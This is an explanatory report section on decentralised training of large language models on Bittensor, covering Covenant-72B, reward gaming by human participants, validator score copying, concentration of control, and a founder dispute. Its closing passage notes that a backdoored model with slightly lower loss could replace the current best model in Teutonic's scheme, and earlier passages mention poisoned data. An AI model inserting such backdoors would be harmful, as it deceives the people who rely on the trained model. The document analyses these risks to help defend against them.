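### Runs with approved participants

Other projects have avoided part of the problem by choosing their participants. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 approved machines. The Psyche network also used approved machines to train Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters. On MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, Lidin and colleagues measured 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2% for Consilience, both far below Covenant-72B. The comparison shows that open admission need not prevent a good result, but not that it is better, because the three models differ in size, data and training method.

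Approving participants makes Sybil attacks much harder and gives the operator somebody to hold responsible. It also makes the assumption behind robust aggregation, that most participants are honest, more plausible. But approval doesn't verify a participant's work. An approved participant can still have a faulty processor, an intruder on the network or poisoned data, so the operator still needs some of the checks that an open run uses.

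### How participants gamed the rewards

Apart from the Christmas attack, most of the documented misconduct in Bittensor's training runs was aimed at collecting unearned pay. Learn Bittensor describes participants who copied updates, and others who earned a good rating, then switched off their machines and kept getting paid because of that rating. The quick checks limit the second tactic because every missing update lowers the score.

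Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, publicly discussed the early runs with Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor. TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF* reports that participants attacked the system or exploited it in ways the developers had not expected. Dare's lesson was "Don't fight your miners," using Bittensor's term for participants. The team stopped trying to control them and tried to design rewards that made useful work the most profitable option.

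Reward schemes are hard to get right. After the 72-billion-parameter run, Covenant AI started Crusades, a contest that paid participants for technical improvements. The team said in TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* that participants "broke" the first version within a day and that the company had to replace it immediately. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* describes rules under which only the top-ranked participant was paid, receiving 5% of the subnet's usual rewards. The subnet destroyed the other 95%, or all of the rewards if it detected cheating.

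ORO Agents, another Bittensor project, runs a contest for AI agents. Its *How we stop miners from abusing our incentive mechanism* gives two reasons why cheating is so persistent: every competitor knows a problem once it has been used for evaluation, and validators can collude with participants. The developers assume that an attacker knows exactly how the scoring works, and combine several defences that fail in different ways.

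Participants who look for an advantage can also help the project. Covenant AI says in *Checkpoint-One*, its progress report on the 72-billion-parameter run, that it usually noticed when participants found a way to train faster, and that it then gave them less time per round. All these accounts come from people involved in the projects and cover only the tricks that somebody noticed.

### Who held the power

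Every participant in the Covenant-72B run averaged the updates using the same calculation, so this step needed no central server. Other parts of the run depended on a few parties.

| Task | INTELLECT-2 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting participants | The company's orchestrator sent invitations | Anyone could register |
| Updating the model | The company's machines | Every participant, using the published list of accepted updates |
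| Checking contributions | The company's validators | Validators who had staked tokens |
| Distributing the model | The company's relay servers | Mainly the validator with the largest stake |
| Setting the rules | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI |

Validators on Bittensor must stake tokens, which they can lose if they behave dishonestly. The network combines scores from several validators, but for simplicity Gauntlet's designers let the validator with the largest stake choose the list of accepted participants and supply the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed. If that validator were malicious, it could fill the list with its own accounts. Even an honest validator could disrupt training by failing. Covenant AI reports that its validator sometimes ran out of memory or became unstable in other ways, which could put participants out of sync.

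Having many other validators is less of a safeguard than it seems. Token holders can delegate their stake to validators, so voting power depends on wealth and reputation. Checking also costs money, which tempts validators to copy each other's scores instead of doing the work. If four validators copy a fifth, all five votes rest on a single check. *BT Weight Copier* (2024), one of Bittensor's own papers, examines this problem. The companion paper, *BT Consensus based Weights*, proposes changing the payment rules to make copying less profitable, and reports that the change helps in simulations but has limits.

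All the updates also passed through cloud storage from one company, Cloudflare. This gave every upload a reliable time stamp, but an outage at Cloudflare could have stopped the run. Covenant AI could change the rules during training, and it revised the reward system partway through to deal with late and unsynchronised updates. For the whole run, the subnet destroyed half of the rewards that participants could otherwise have earned.

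### The dispute at Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after announcing Covenant-72B, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Three people jointly approve upgrades to the network's software, and Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled all three votes. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to the company's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and selling tokens to put pressure on it. Dare and Steeves had co-written the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

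Steeves denied the allegations the next day, saying in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) that he cannot suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because they were not running, and that the sales were worth less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts because Dare was removing honest criticism. He said he did not know what the claim about infrastructure meant, and he did not respond to the allegation that he controlled the upgrades.

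That allegation is the most important one for anyone relying on the network's checks, because whoever controls upgrades can change how the network counts scores and pays participants. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports an analysis of the blockchain's records by a website called Tao Papers, which claims that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signatories approved them within minutes. The website appeared on the day Dare left, which suggests that its publishers had an interest in the dispute. Quick approval does not prove that the other signatories had no choice.

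Steeves said in his defence that his sales had affected the subnets' payments only in the way that anybody's would. This means that a large investor on Bittensor can reduce a training project's funding by selling, without any special privilege.

The price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. Such a fall also weakens any check that relies on deposits in the same token. At a 5% audit rate, a 20-cent deposit would deter a free-rider from skipping a one-cent batch, but this fall would have cut the deposit's value to about 17 cents, which is not enough to deter them.

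### After the split

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by a company that sells blockchain services, reports that Dare sold about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, and that other participants restarted the three subnets from their public code. If so, the run depended less on its founders than a company's private project would. The post also describes a proposal to make subnet owners lock up tokens for months or years. This would discourage sudden departures but give more power to those who can afford to lock up the most. OpenAgents' *OAPN #3* reports that some people connected with Covenant AI's training work moved to another project.

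Subnet 3 restarted under the name Teutonic and announced a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. When TAO Daily published *Teutonic is live*, the subnet was still testing its method on a model with about 1 billion parameters.

Teutonic dropped the averaging of updates. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*, a participant submits a complete model, trained by any method, which must have the same structure as the current best one and achieve a lower loss. This leaves fewer intermediate steps to fake, and participants no longer need the same hardware as each other. But it makes backdoors more dangerous, because a model with a hidden backdoor and a slightly lower loss would completely replace the current best one. In Covenant-72B, averaging diluted a malicious update with about 16 others.
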